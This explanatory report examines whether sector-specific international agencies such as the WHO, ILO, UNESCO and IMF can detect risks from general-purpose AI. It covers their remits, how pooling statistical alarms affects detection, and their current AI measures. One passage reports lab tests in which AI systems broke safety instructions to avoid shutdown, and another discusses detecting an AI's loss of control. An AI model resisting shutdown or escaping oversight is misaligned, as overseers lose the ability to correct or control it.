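# Can Sector-Specific International Agencies Detect Risks from General-Purpose AI?

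## What are these agencies, and what does detecting a risk involve?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are sector agencies, international bodies whose founding treaties limit each of them to one field. Governments created all four between 1919 and 1946. General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) has spread since late 2022, and a single system can cause harm in several of these fields or in one that none of the four agencies covers. Can agencies that each monitor one field notice such harms early enough to warn anyone?

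A user can ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about a chest pain, have it draft a report that a junior colleague would once have written, and ask it where to put her savings. These uses of the same program concern different agencies. A wrong answer about the chest pain is a matter for the WHO, and the junior colleague's lost work is a matter for the ILO. Bad investment advice becomes a matter for the IMF if enough people follow it at once.

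### One system in every sector

General-purpose AI can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. This is in substance the definition in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty scientists on a panel that the General Assembly established. Task-specific AI is the opposite. For example, a program that only reads mammograms is used in hospitals, so hospital regulators know where to find it.

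General-purpose AI systems have broad abilities because of how developers build them. In the first stage, pre-training, a developer feeds a model an enormous quantity of human writing, images and code, and the model learns to predict the patterns in it. That material covers medicine, contract law and bookkeeping, so one round of training gives the model some competence in each. The developer then sells access to the model as a chat product and as a service that other firms' software calls over the internet. A clinic's note-taking tool, a recruiter's screening tool and a bank's help desk may therefore all run on one model, and all three can change at once if the developer replaces it.

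General-purpose AI also spreads fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and the United Nations panel counts over a billion people who now use conversational AI every week. The panel also writes that "reportedly" one chatbot conversation in four concerns health or wellness. That figure is uncertain, and wellness presumably includes sleep tips, but even half that share would make chatbots a large, unlicensed source of medical advice. The panel uses healthcare to show that the same technology can carry different stakes. Clinicians use general-purpose systems to cut their paperwork, which the systems do well, while patients ask the same systems diagnostic questions.

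### Four agencies and a board

An agency's remit is the set of subjects that its founding treaty or charter authorises it to work on. Remits shape what agencies produce on AI. For the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), a working group of more than forty UN bodies listed the instruments that might apply to AI and found that their scope varied with the mandates of the bodies responsible for them. The legal details that matter most for detection are who must report to an agency and whether the agency can request more information.

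| Agency | Founding text | Remit | Who reports to it | May it demand information? | May it deal directly with companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Constitution, 1946 | Health, including mental health | Member governments, yearly | Yes, from governments, as far as "practicable" | On a voluntary basis, under its own rules for non-state actors |
| ILO | Constitution, 1919 | Work and working conditions | Member governments, on labour standards; unions and employers' organisations may add comments | Yes, from governments | Through employers' organisations, which have seats in its governing organs |
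| UNESCO | Constitution, 1945 | Education, science, culture and communication | Member governments, when its General Conference asks | Yes, from governments, on laws, regulations and statistics | On a voluntary basis |
| IMF | Articles of Agreement, 1944 | The monetary system and members' economic policies | Member governments | Yes, from governments, short of detail that exposes a single firm | Formally, it deals with members through their treasuries, central banks and similar bodies |

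All four can require information from governments, and none can require it from a company.

The WHO has a broad remit. Its constitution, which opens its *Basic documents* (2020), defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being". The WHO's listed functions include work on mental health and, with other agencies where necessary, on economic and working conditions. A good part of the risk from general-purpose AI could arguably fall under those headings. The WHO's powers to gather information are weaker, and they depend on governments. Members must report each year on the health of their people, send in important health laws and published statistics, and supply further information on request "as may be practicable". The WHO may cooperate with a national organisation, governmental or not, only if that country's government consents. A separate framework sets the terms on which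 WHO staff may work with private companies, but companies can decline to answer the WHO's questions.

Of these agencies, the IMF can request the most information. According to the IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, its key functions include surveillance, the routine review of the monetary system and of members' economic policies, and members must give it the data it needs. The IMF's directors have accepted, however, that a country with limited statistical capacity may define certain indicators in its own way. A larger gap is that, under the 1944 text, which the National Library of New Zealand holds in digitised form, members need not disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. The US statute, printed in OpenJurist's *22 USC 286f*, lets the president compel any person to supply data that the IMF has requested, but similarly bars the government from passing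 it on in a form that reveals any person's affairs.

The confidentiality rule matters little for banking, since a country has many banks and their total is informative. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are so few that a national total would come close to disclosing each one's figures. The rule would probably block most of the questions an IMF economist would want to ask.

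The ILO differs from the other agencies because employers and workers sit in it alongside governments. A union that sees its members' jobs changing can raise the issue from inside the ILO, a position no patients' group has at the WHO. The ILO's head, Gilbert Houngbo, won a second term in November 2026, and his stated priorities include the effects of AI on work, according to Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026). In an interview in Arab News' *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate* (2026), UNESCO's chief, Khaled el-Enany, proposed that his agency become a "true moderator" of the worldwide debate on AI risk. Moderating that debate would be useful, but someone would still have to find the risks.

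The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which is not a UN agency, also monitors financial risk. The G20 governments set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies such as the IMF. It operates under a charter instead of a treaty, and its decisions are not legally binding. Like the four agencies, it is limited to one field, in its case the stability of the financial system, so a danger from AI falls within its scope only once it threatens that system.

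### From signal to warning

Detection here takes four steps: signal, recognition, sharing and warning. Suppose a developer updates a popular chatbot, and the new version misstates the safe dose of a common painkiller when people ask in Portuguese. Emergency doctors in Lisbon and Maputo each treat a few cases of poisoning. Those cases are the signal, which can be any observation that could show a hazard, including a test result, a court case or a shift in statistics. Recognition happens when someone, perhaps a toxicologist who asks what her patients had been reading, sees that the cases have one cause and that it will go on producing more. Sharing happens when she tells the others who need to know, such as her regulator, the WHO and doctors in Brazil. The warning is a statement to governments or the public that the danger exists.

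A chain like this can break at any step. The doctors in Maputo may never ask about chatbots, or the regulator may not act on the toxicologist's letter. The developer's own staff are best placed to spot the fault, because they know the date of the update and can search the conversations, but no treaty obliges them to tell any of the agencies.

Detecting a risk is separate from having the power to act on it. The WHO cannot withdraw a chatbot from sale, since recalls and fines belong to national governments. It can make recommendations on anything within its remit, but it can adopt regulations only on quarantine, the naming of diseases, diagnostic standards, and the safety and advertising of medicines and similar products. Those regulations take effect for every member that does not opt out. Critics who call UN agencies toothless are usually complaining about this lack of enforcement power.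 They can be right, but an agency without it may still be the first to notice a risk. The right to demand information is also a power, but it counts here as part of detection because an agency needs it at the very first step.

### Inside one remit, across several, outside all

The painkiller error falls within one agency's remit. Its cause is software, but its victims are patients, whom the health system can find, count and report. Ryan Nabil, an American technology-policy analyst, thinks most AI risks are of this sort, at least in the short and medium term. He argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that these risks differ so much between sectors that existing UN agencies should each build expertise in their own. For example, he assigns autonomous weapons to arms control, facial recognition to human rights, and the unequal spread of AI capabilities to development.

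The argument is a good one for harms that depend on how people use a system. Knowing what a wrong dose does to a liver takes a doctor, and AI specialists cannot fill that gap. But Nabil's examples are easy to sort partly because he chose them to be distinct, and facial recognition is normally a task-specific tool anyway. Suppose the faulty update has damaged the model's arithmetic in general. The same fault now corrupts payrolls and loan calculations as well as doses. This is a cross-cutting risk, one whose causes or effects fall within several agencies' remits, or partly outside all of them. The WHO might see some poisonings and the ILO some complaints about wages, but neither would have evidence that the two are connected. Nabil's division of labour therefore suits hazards that come from how a model is used better than hazards that come from the model itself.

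Some risks also fall outside every agency's remit, at least until they cause harm. The United Nations panel reports that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that in laboratory tests some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such results do not injure patients or affect exchange rates. The WHO's definition of health is broad enough to cover anything that could kill people, but its routine information consists of health reports and statistics, where a risk of this kind would appear only after people had been hurt.

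### Who still belongs

Reports come from members, so it matters which countries belong. The United States gave the WHO notice of withdrawal in January 2025, and a year later the US health department's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the exit was complete. The WHO disagrees. Its constitution has no provision for leaving, and the United States joined in 1948 on the condition that it could leave after a year's notice if it had paid its dues, which it has not done. On this view the United States is still a member, in arrears. In May 2026 a committee of the WHO's assembly agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million is still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Argentina's status is also unsettled: the assembly took note of its notice of withdrawal but, Health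 Policy Watch reported, declined to recognise the departure.

This kind of unsettled membership has a precedent. When seven Soviet-bloc states walked out in 1949 and 1950, the WHO listed them as inactive members and later let them return for a fraction of their unpaid dues. For now, though, a senior American health official has ruled out rejoining or even attending as an observer. The US government plans to work on disease surveillance with individual countries instead, according to The Jerusalem Post.

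The United States remains a full member of UNESCO until its withdrawal takes effect on December 31, 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). It still belongs to the ILO and could not now leave before late 2028, because members must give two years' notice. But it owed the ILO $328 million in June 2026, and the agency was considering cutting 120 posts, according to KSL's *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues*.

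This matters more because AI companies are concentrated in two countries. The United Nations panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and it finds that companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. China belongs to all four agencies. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and the US government, the only one with legal authority over all of them, no longer accepts any duty to answer the WHO.

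The American exit from the WHO is a smaller loss for detecting AI risks than it may appear. Membership never obliged Washington to share the results of safety tests on AI models, and most people who use American chatbots live in countries that still report to the WHO, so injuries would show up in those countries' figures. But the WHO now has a harder time getting information from before anyone is hurt, such as test results and incident logs, which an American government on good terms with it could have chosen to share. The loss of funding is probably more immediate. According to Health Policy Watch, the exit forced the WHO to cut its base budget by 21 per cent and lay off nearly a quarter of its staff, and recognising new hazards takes staff time.

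The United States has a secure position at the IMF and strong reason to stay. Votes there depend on financial contributions, whereas each WHO member has one vote. The largest IMF decisions need 85 per cent of the total vote, so the United States, with about a sixth, can block them alone. The IMF is also the agency to which the United States does not have to disclose the affairs of any single company.

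## How can every agency miss a risk that is visible in total?

An AI update that corrupts doses, payrolls and loan calculations would leave evidence with several agencies, but all of them could still stay silent, for four reasons. Each may have too little of the evidence to notice a problem. The developer may hold the decisive evidence, while the agencies monitor users. An agency that fears a false alarm may wait for stronger proof than it will ever get. And each agency may assume the problem is another's responsibility.

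### A signal in four pieces

A worked example shows how much evidence can be wasted when agencies split it. The figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real agency's abilities.

Suppose four agencies each track one statistic, such as poisonings or wage complaints, that fluctuates from month to month even when nothing is wrong. The standard deviation measures the usual size of these fluctuations, so a reading of 2 means that the statistic is two standard deviations above its normal level. Now suppose a faulty AI system raises each reading by 1.2 on average. A reading of 1.2 would not alarm any official, since chance alone produces one at least that high more than a tenth of the time.

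Any agency can catch more risks by raising more alarms, so a fair comparison has to hold the false-alarm rate constant. Suppose the overall chance of a false alarm is 2.5%. If the four agencies act separately, each must keep its own false-alarm rate near 0.63%, which means ignoring any reading below about 2.49. Each agency then has only about a 10% chance of noticing the faulty system, and the chance that at least one of the four notices it is about 34%.

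Suppose instead that the four agencies send their readings to one office, which adds them up. The true signals sum to 4.8. The random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only 2 (the square root of four), and the combined reading averages 4.8/2 = 2.4. Because the office runs one test instead of four, it can raise the alarm at 1.96 and still keep false alarms at 2.5%. It detects the faulty system about 67% of the time, using only evidence the agencies already had.

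Pooling can also make detection worse. Suppose the faulty system gives wrong doses and does nothing else, so that the whole signal falls on the health agency. The signal is now 2.4, which makes the two cases equally hard, in that an observer who knew in advance which readings to examine would catch either fault 67% of the time. Separate alarms now catch the fault about 47% of the time. The pooling office catches it only about 22% of the time, because it combines the health agency's reading with three that contain only noise, and the combined reading averages only 1.2.

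The agencies could also do both, giving half of the permitted false alarms to the specialists and half to the pooling office.

| Arrangement | Diffuse risk (1.2 at each agency) | Concentrated risk (2.4 at one agency) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate alarms | 34% | 47% |
| Pooled alarm | 67% | 22% |
| Both, sharing the false-alarm allowance | At least 56% | At least 37% |

Pooling agencies' data makes diffuse risks easier to detect but concentrated ones harder. Nobody knows beforehand which kind the next AI hazard will be, so using both pooled and separate analysis is sensible, although in hindsight one of them alone would always have been better.

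Statisticians have found the same trade-off on a much larger scale. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) studies how to detect a signal that appears in only a few of many readings, when nobody knows which ones. With 10,000 readings, a combined test does about as well as any test can when roughly a hundred or more carry the signal, and separate tests are best when roughly ten or fewer do. Between those numbers, both methods can fail badly. The combined test adds the squares of the readings, so it can detect falls as well as rises. The pooling office has an easier task because it assumes that harm pushes every reading upwards, so it can add the readings without squaring them. Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend a method called higher criticism, which counts the readings above a moderate level and tests whether there are more than chance would produce.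 Four agencies are too few for these results to apply directly, but agencies could use the same idea by reporting their near misses to each other, so that somebody could notice if there were too many.

Agencies can also pool evidence without handing over their files. *Unstructured sequential testing in sensor networks* (2013) analyses sensors that report to a central point over time when nobody knows which of them have picked up a signal. It derives tests that need very little communication and, when error rates are low, still reach a decision about as fast as possible. An agency with confidential data might likewise send only a short score. Unlike a sensor, however, an agency has to agree to a scoring rule and then apply it honestly. Even departments within a single organisation can fail to combine what they know, as the IMF's did before the 2008 crisis.

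The illustration generously assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, that every statistic has a known normal level, and that each agency looks only once. Normal levels are hard to establish when chatbots are only a few years old. Independence matters most for the result, and it could fail if, for example, a recession raised wage complaints, loan defaults and illness together, whatever AI systems were doing. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.3, the errors would cancel less well, and the pooled alarm would catch the diffuse risk about 41% of the time, against about 30% for separate alarms. If the errors were identical, four readings would give no more information than one, and both arrangements would catch the risk 22% of the time. An office that overlooked the correlation of 0.3 and kept its alarm threshold at 1.96 would also raise false alarms nearly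 8% of the time instead of 2.5%.

### Evidence that stays with the developer

Pooling the agencies' readings works only if they contain some trace of the risk. If they contain none, the pooled alarm goes off 2.5% of the time, as often as when there is no risk.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but they don't disclose much of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information that accumulates after release into data on how other firms have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and impacts and incidents. Sector agencies mostly see impacts. In the painkiller example, the developer might find the error in its logs within hours, while a health ministry would have to wait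 for patients to be diagnosed and their cases reported.

The gap is wider for the most serious risks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines whether outsiders could use public information to detect a loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. It concludes that the most important traces would probably lie in cloud providers' logs, billing records, developers' internal data and network traffic. Private companies hold all of these, so outside monitoring can give some early warning but will miss much of what matters unless the law requires disclosure.

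Companies also use models internally before they release them, or without ever releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the circular problem this creates for regulators. To show that a law covers a company, a regulator needs to know how much computing power the company used, what its model can do and where the model is running. But the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the company. Requiring developers to register themselves would solve this problem, but California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, does not require it. International agencies are even further from this information, because they ask governments that may not have it.

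Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* that all the UN's substantive work concerns the "demand side" of AI, where people feel its effects. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, although British and American government institutes test leading models under voluntary agreements. He would build a UN equivalent and points to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and sets out the usual objections to the comparison: AI has uses everywhere, private firms develop it, and outsiders have trouble detecting it. These are reasons to doubt that nuclear inspection would transfer to AI, but they do not weaken Accascina's diagnosis, since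 the harder AI is to observe from outside, the more an observer needs access to the developers.

It would still be a mistake to stop monitoring users, because some harms appear only after months of conversation or when thousands of firms adopt the same tool, and a developer's tests before release may miss them.

### The price of a false alarm

In 2008 American officials investigating an outbreak of food poisoning suspected tomatoes. They eventually traced it to a Mexican farm with contaminated irrigation water. Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, points out that tomatoes were not a bad guess, because the farm grew them alongside peppers. By then many tomato farmers had ploughed under entire crops and lost a growing season. After such an episode, officials will probably want stronger evidence before they name a product again.

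Splitting responsibility among agencies strengthens this caution. Let C be the harm from a false warning and L the loss if a real risk goes unannounced. A body that weighs both should warn when it thinks the probability of the risk is above C / (C + L). If L is four times C, a warning is worthwhile at any probability above 20%. Suppose the loss is divided equally among four agencies, each of which counts only the harm within its own remit but bears the full embarrassment of a false warning. Each agency's loss then equals C, so it waits until the probability is above 50%. Between 20% and 50%, all four agencies stay silent about a risk that deserves a warning, even though each is acting conscientiously.

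In the earlier illustration, such caution would make the diffuse risk harder to detect. If each agency ignored every reading below 3, separate alarms would catch it about 14% of the time instead of 34%. If each sounded its alarm at 1.96, they would catch it about 64% of the time, but at least one agency would raise a false alarm nearly 10% of the time. The pooling office would catch it slightly more often, with about a quarter as many false alarms.

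People can also learn to disbelieve a signal. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of aviation safety, reports that the industry once thought the loss of all four engines on a Boeing 747 so improbable that it taught pilots to treat indications of it as an instrument fault. The paper also discusses the 1989 crash of a British Midland airliner at Kegworth, England. One engine had probably caught fire, and the pilot shut down the other. Vibration gauges showed the mistake, but the pilot disregarded them because such gauges had a reputation for unreliability. Anecdotes about chatbots have a similar reputation, often deservedly, and an agency that routinely dismisses them will also dismiss the true ones.

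### Somebody else's responsibility

Suppose an employer gives its staff a wellness chatbot, and the chatbot offers harmful advice on stress. The ILO could take this up as a working conditions issue and the WHO as a mental health issue. Whichever acts first uses staff time and risks being wrong, while both benefit from the findings. Each therefore has a reason to wait and may read the other's silence as a sign that there is nothing to find.

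The law professor William Buzbee calls this the regulatory commons problem. In the tragedy of the commons, many users exhaust a shared pasture. Buzbee argues that many potential regulators can likewise neglect a shared problem, even one that the public widely recognises, because each has only a weak incentive to deal with it. *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem* (2021) extends the idea to biotechnology in Hawai'i, where federal, state and local rules overlap and three counties passed their own ordinances. This neglect differs from a gap in the law because several bodies have the authority to act but none uses it.

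There is disagreement about how much watchers slacken when others are watching too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could reduce security. In his model of shirking, one guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, two guards together are 84% effective, four are 76% effective, and six are 0% effective.

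Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how the slackening works. If each additional guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, four guards reach about 92%, and with a cut of 5% they reach about 98%. Bunn notes that extra guards can even make each guard braver, since a guard who expects to lose is likely to run. An agency might likewise be readier to issue a warning if others would sign it. Bunn found no public data on how strong any of these effects are, and he proposed measuring them in mock attacks. Agencies could run a similar test by planting a fictitious AI hazard in several agencies' reports, with their leaders' consent, and counting how many of them follow it up.

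### When overlapping specialists are enough

Some scholars see overlap as a safeguard. If four agencies each had an even chance of detecting a risk, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time, provided that their failures were independent. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), sets out the legal version of this argument, which draws an analogy with aircraft that have several engines but can fly on one. Food stamps and tax credits for low earners both relieve poverty, so if one programme fails, the other may still work. Doran also notes that the dominant academic view condemns such duplication as waste. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) summarises the work of the legal scholars Farber and O'Connell, who take a middle view. They argue that agencies with equal and overlapping authority compete to some degree,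 which has both benefits and drawbacks.

The argument holds only if each agency can recognise the risk alone, their failures are independent, and none becomes less vigilant because the others are watching. The four agencies often fail to meet the first condition because their remits differ more than they overlap. If patients are taking the wrong dose, for example, the IMF cannot back up the WHO. Redundancy works best when remits overlap, as with the wellness chatbot, and each agency sees a strong signal. It achieves little when the signal is weak and diffuse. In the illustration, four agencies acting separately raised the chance of detection only from 10% to 34%.

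Each additional agency is also another source of false alarms. Boeing made a similar argument about engines, saying its 777 was safer with two than with four because each additional engine could fail catastrophically. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 2.5% with eight agencies instead of four, each would have to ignore readings below about 2.73, and separate alarms would catch the concentrated risk about 38% of the time instead of 47%.

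Independence is hard to achieve in practice. In June 1982 all four engines of a British Airways 747 failed over the Indian Ocean because the aircraft had flown into a cloud of volcanic ash. Downer explains that engineers try to avoid such shared failures by giving backup systems different inputs. Some aircraft, for instance, measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Experiments show that differences in design improve safety, but by less than full independence would.

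Sector agencies have an advantage here because they draw on very different sources, such as hospital records, union complaints and bank accounts. But they all depend on governments for most of their reports and on AI developers for whatever the developers choose to publish. If a company doesn't disclose a failed safety test, none of the agencies will know about it, and adding agencies that monitor only users would not reveal it.

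## What do the agencies measure about AI now?

All four agencies and the FSB had published work on AI by the end of 2025. The ILO scores jobs by how much of the work AI could do, UNESCO assesses how ready countries are for AI, and the FSB asks financial regulators how they monitor it. The IMF publishes occasional economic studies, and the WHO mostly gives advice. A developer can change a model overnight for users in every sector, so it matters whether any of these instruments would detect the change.

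### Jobs that AI could change

The ILO has the most elaborate instrument, an index of how far generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) could take over the tasks in each occupation. The ILO developed the method in 2023 and refined it in 2025 with Poland's National Research Institute, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). In *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,640 people from every major occupational group about how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks, sampled from the 29,753 in Poland's official list of occupations. They collected 52,558 ratings, about 18 per task, and compared them with the views of a smaller group of international experts, who discussed the scores over several rounds. The researchers then used all this to develop an AI assistant that predicted scores for the tasks in the international classification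 of occupations.

The often-quoted figure of nearly 30,000 tasks therefore describes the list that the researchers sampled. People rated fewer than a tenth of them.

The index places each occupation according to the average of its task scores and their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. Suppose two occupations both average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one, every task scores 0.5. In the other, half the tasks score 0.9 and half score 0.1, giving a standard deviation of 0.4. A worker in the second occupation could hand half the tasks to a machine and keep the rest, while no task in the first is clearly safe. The index has four bands of rising exposure, from Gradient 1, where the average is low and scores vary widely between tasks, to Gradient 4, where nearly all tasks score high. Two further categories hold occupations with minimal or no exposure. *Disruption without Dividend?*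 (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) cites American evidence that demand for labour falls as average exposure rises but increases with the spread of the scores.

On this measure, one worker in four works in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3% of workers are in the highest band. Clerical jobs score highest. Because women hold many of those jobs, 4.7% of employed women are in the highest band, compared with 2.4% of men. In high-income countries, the figures are 9.6% and 3.5%. Overall exposure ranges from 11% of employment in low-income countries to 34% in high-income ones.

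These scores record whether AI could do a task and do not forecast job losses. An employer may still find the software too expensive or unreliable, or be legally barred from using it. Cheaper output can also raise demand and create jobs. The ILO's research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) adds that a list of existing tasks cannot be used to predict how firms will reorganise work. For example, typewriter repair collapsed as a trade once offices bought computers, although no robot had taken over the repairs. The brief recommends treating exposure scores as "early warning indicators" and reading them alongside data on employment, wages and the actual use of AI.

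The index depends on what the raters believe AI can do, and for early warning this weakness matters more than the confusion with job loss. In an earlier case described in the ILO brief, Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts which occupations computers could take over, for a study published in 2017. The experts assumed that most creative, social and analytical work would stay out of reach. The study's scores correlated negatively with wages (−0.56), so low-paid work looked most at risk. A later measure by Felten and colleagues, designed around AI's abilities, correlated positively with wages (0.54). Writing and analysis now rank among the most exposed tasks. Expert opinion was therefore misleading in the years before AI's abilities jumped, when a warning would have been most useful. Asking workers adds knowledge of how jobs are done, but the brief notes that workers often misjudge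 the technology out of fear or unfamiliarity.

Comparing editions of the index does not solve this. The 2023 edition relied mainly on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to score the tasks, while the 2025 edition also drew on workers and experts. An occupation's score may therefore have changed because AI improved or because the ILO changed its method.

The ILO has applied the index to new questions in 2026, but it still uses the 2025 scores, although AI models have improved a great deal since then. In March, Gmyrek and colleagues found that measures of this kind overstate the effect of AI in poorer countries, because workers there do fewer of the analytical tasks that AI is good at than people with the same job title in richer countries. They also found that even in poor countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have an internet connection, while many of those whom it could help do not.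 Disruption may therefore reach poor countries before the benefits do.

In July the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) applied the scores to Southeast Asia. By its estimate, 22.9% of the region's workers, nearly 80 million people, work in occupations with more than minimal exposure. The labour surveys used for Laos and Myanmar date from 2017 and 2020, and Malaysia is missing because the ILO has no access to its detailed survey data. To measure how widely the public uses AI, the ILO used figures from Microsoft, which sells AI products. Those figures count anyone who has used a generative AI product, at work or at home.

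The ILO brief also compared exposure with employment trends. Employment in highly exposed occupations was still growing across the region, and the ILO found no large-scale job losses. On several indicators, young workers in those occupations fared worse than older ones, but youth unemployment had not risen markedly.

General employment statistics might not reveal AI's effect on young workers even if it were real. An American study cited by Gmyrek and colleagues found that, among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by around 13% relative to less exposed ones. In Indonesia, 4% of workers under 25 are in the top band of the ILO index. If that group shrank by 13%, total youth employment would fall by about half of one per cent, which an ordinary slowdown could easily hide. An official who knew which occupations to watch, however, would be looking for a fall of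 13%. The best argument for using the index to detect risks is that it can help statisticians choose those occupations, even if its scores are rough.

The ILO seems to be watching AI's effect on jobs. Its January 2026 trends report said that the possible size of the effect on young people "warrants close monitoring", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Global unemployment to hold steady, but decent jobs lacking*. In August the agency put global youth unemployment at 12.4% for 2025, up from 12.3% in 2023, and warned that AI could add to the pressure, according to *Global youth unemployment rises amid sluggish job creation and looming AI risk* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The ILO blamed the increase itself on weak growth, geopolitical tension and slow job creation. Labour statistics can show that young people are struggling, but it is harder to separate out the part due to AI.

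The index also covers only one kind of harm at work, the automation of people's tasks. A recruiter's screening tool that rejects older applicants would harm them without automating any of their tasks, so their exposure scores would not reflect it.

### Countries that are ready or not

UNESCO's main instrument, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, assesses governments. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, then asked for a way of "identifying their status at specific moments", in UNESCO's words, as they progressed toward readiness. The methodology followed in December 2022. UNESCO (2025) told a UN commission on science and technology that more than 70 countries were using it by late 2025.

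An assessment covers five dimensions of a country: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. The evidence consists of statistics and consultations with officials, academics, companies and civil society. India's assessment, launched in 2026, drew on more than 600 participants, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. The findings mostly concern a country's capacity to use and govern AI:

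- In South Africa 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a world average of roughly 44%.
- Indonesia spent 0.2% of its national income on research and development.
- In Kenya 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, against 44% in towns, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.
- In Chile, ministries had trouble coordinating on the quality and sharing of data.

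This information is useful to a minister, but it includes very little about the AI systems that people in those countries use, most of which come from abroad. A country with good laws and fast internet could do well on all five dimensions while half its students relied on a chatbot that taught them false history.

Senegal's assessment came closest to a finding about AI systems themselves. Farming and environmental tools trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas had worked badly in the countryside and in local languages. This is a signal of harm that the people consulted for a country assessment were well placed to report. But the tools were built for particular jobs, and the assessment could record the failure only after it had happened.

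How often a country is assessed depends partly on funding. UNESCO runs many of the assessments through projects that each cover a group of countries, financed by the Patrick McGovern Foundation, the Japanese government and the European Commission. That is a reasonable way to pay for a first round, but surveillance would require reassessing every country on a schedule, and a model can change many times between assessments.

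UNESCO has also tested models directly. In March 2024 it published a study of bias against women and girls in three language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. The researchers had the models complete sentences and write stories. One model placed women in domestic roles four times as often as men. When a sentence began with "a gay person is", about 70% of Llama 2's completions and 60% of GPT-2's were negative.

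The results are out of date, since GPT-2 was already five years old when the study appeared and few people still use any of the three models. The method is more useful, because an agency with a modest budget could put the same questions to each new release and publish the scores. UNESCO needed no treaty right or developer's consent, since anyone can question a public model, and Meta and OpenAI had released Llama 2 and GPT-2 for download. In 2025 UNESCO issued a handbook on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) so that other organisations could run their own tests, but the handbook doesn't give UNESCO regular results that it could check for changes.

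### Health advice without health data

The WHO's main text on general-purpose AI is its guidance on large multimodal models, published in January 2024. These models accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, and can respond in a different form. The guidance discusses five uses: diagnosis and clinical care, answering patients' questions, paperwork, training doctors and nurses, and research. It makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and health services. All are advisory, and members need not tell the WHO whether they follow them.

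The WHO advises governments to require independent audits, after release, of any large multimodal model in wide use, and to have the results published with separate figures for users of different ages, races and disabilities. If governments adopted this advice, it would greatly help detection, because the audits would produce evidence about how models behave with real patients, which the WHO lacks. As things stand, though, the evidence would exist only where a government had made audits compulsory, and it would reach the WHO only if somebody sent it.

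The WHO's monitoring covers health systems. In November 2025 its European office reported on a survey answered by 50 of the region's 53 member states. Half of the 50 already used chatbots to deal with patients, and only four had a national AI strategy specifically for health. The survey could not show whether the chatbots gave good advice, because health ministries answered it and few of them would know. The WHO issued a statement on chatbots in 2026.

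### What the IMF's economists estimate

The IMF's best-known work on AI is an estimate from January 2024 that almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to it, with about 60% exposed in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. The ILO's figure of one in four is much lower, partly because it covers only generative AI and partly because the two agencies scored exposure differently, so the difference doesn't show that exposure has fallen. According to an ILO brief on exposure, some researchers use the word to mean a risk of automation, others a chance of assistance, and others simply change.

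Later in 2024 the IMF published an index of how well prepared 174 economies were for AI, based on their digital infrastructure, workforce, regulation and capacity for innovation. It resembles UNESCO's assessments, except that economists compile it from existing statistics, without national consultations.

The IMF's regular country reviews, normally held once a year with each member, are closer to true surveillance. They cover a member's economic policies, so AI comes up through its effects on growth, employment or the condition of the banks. South Korea's 2025 review, for instance, came with a background paper on AI and the Korean economy. The reviews are a good occasion to ask finance ministries about AI, but the ministries can report only what they know.

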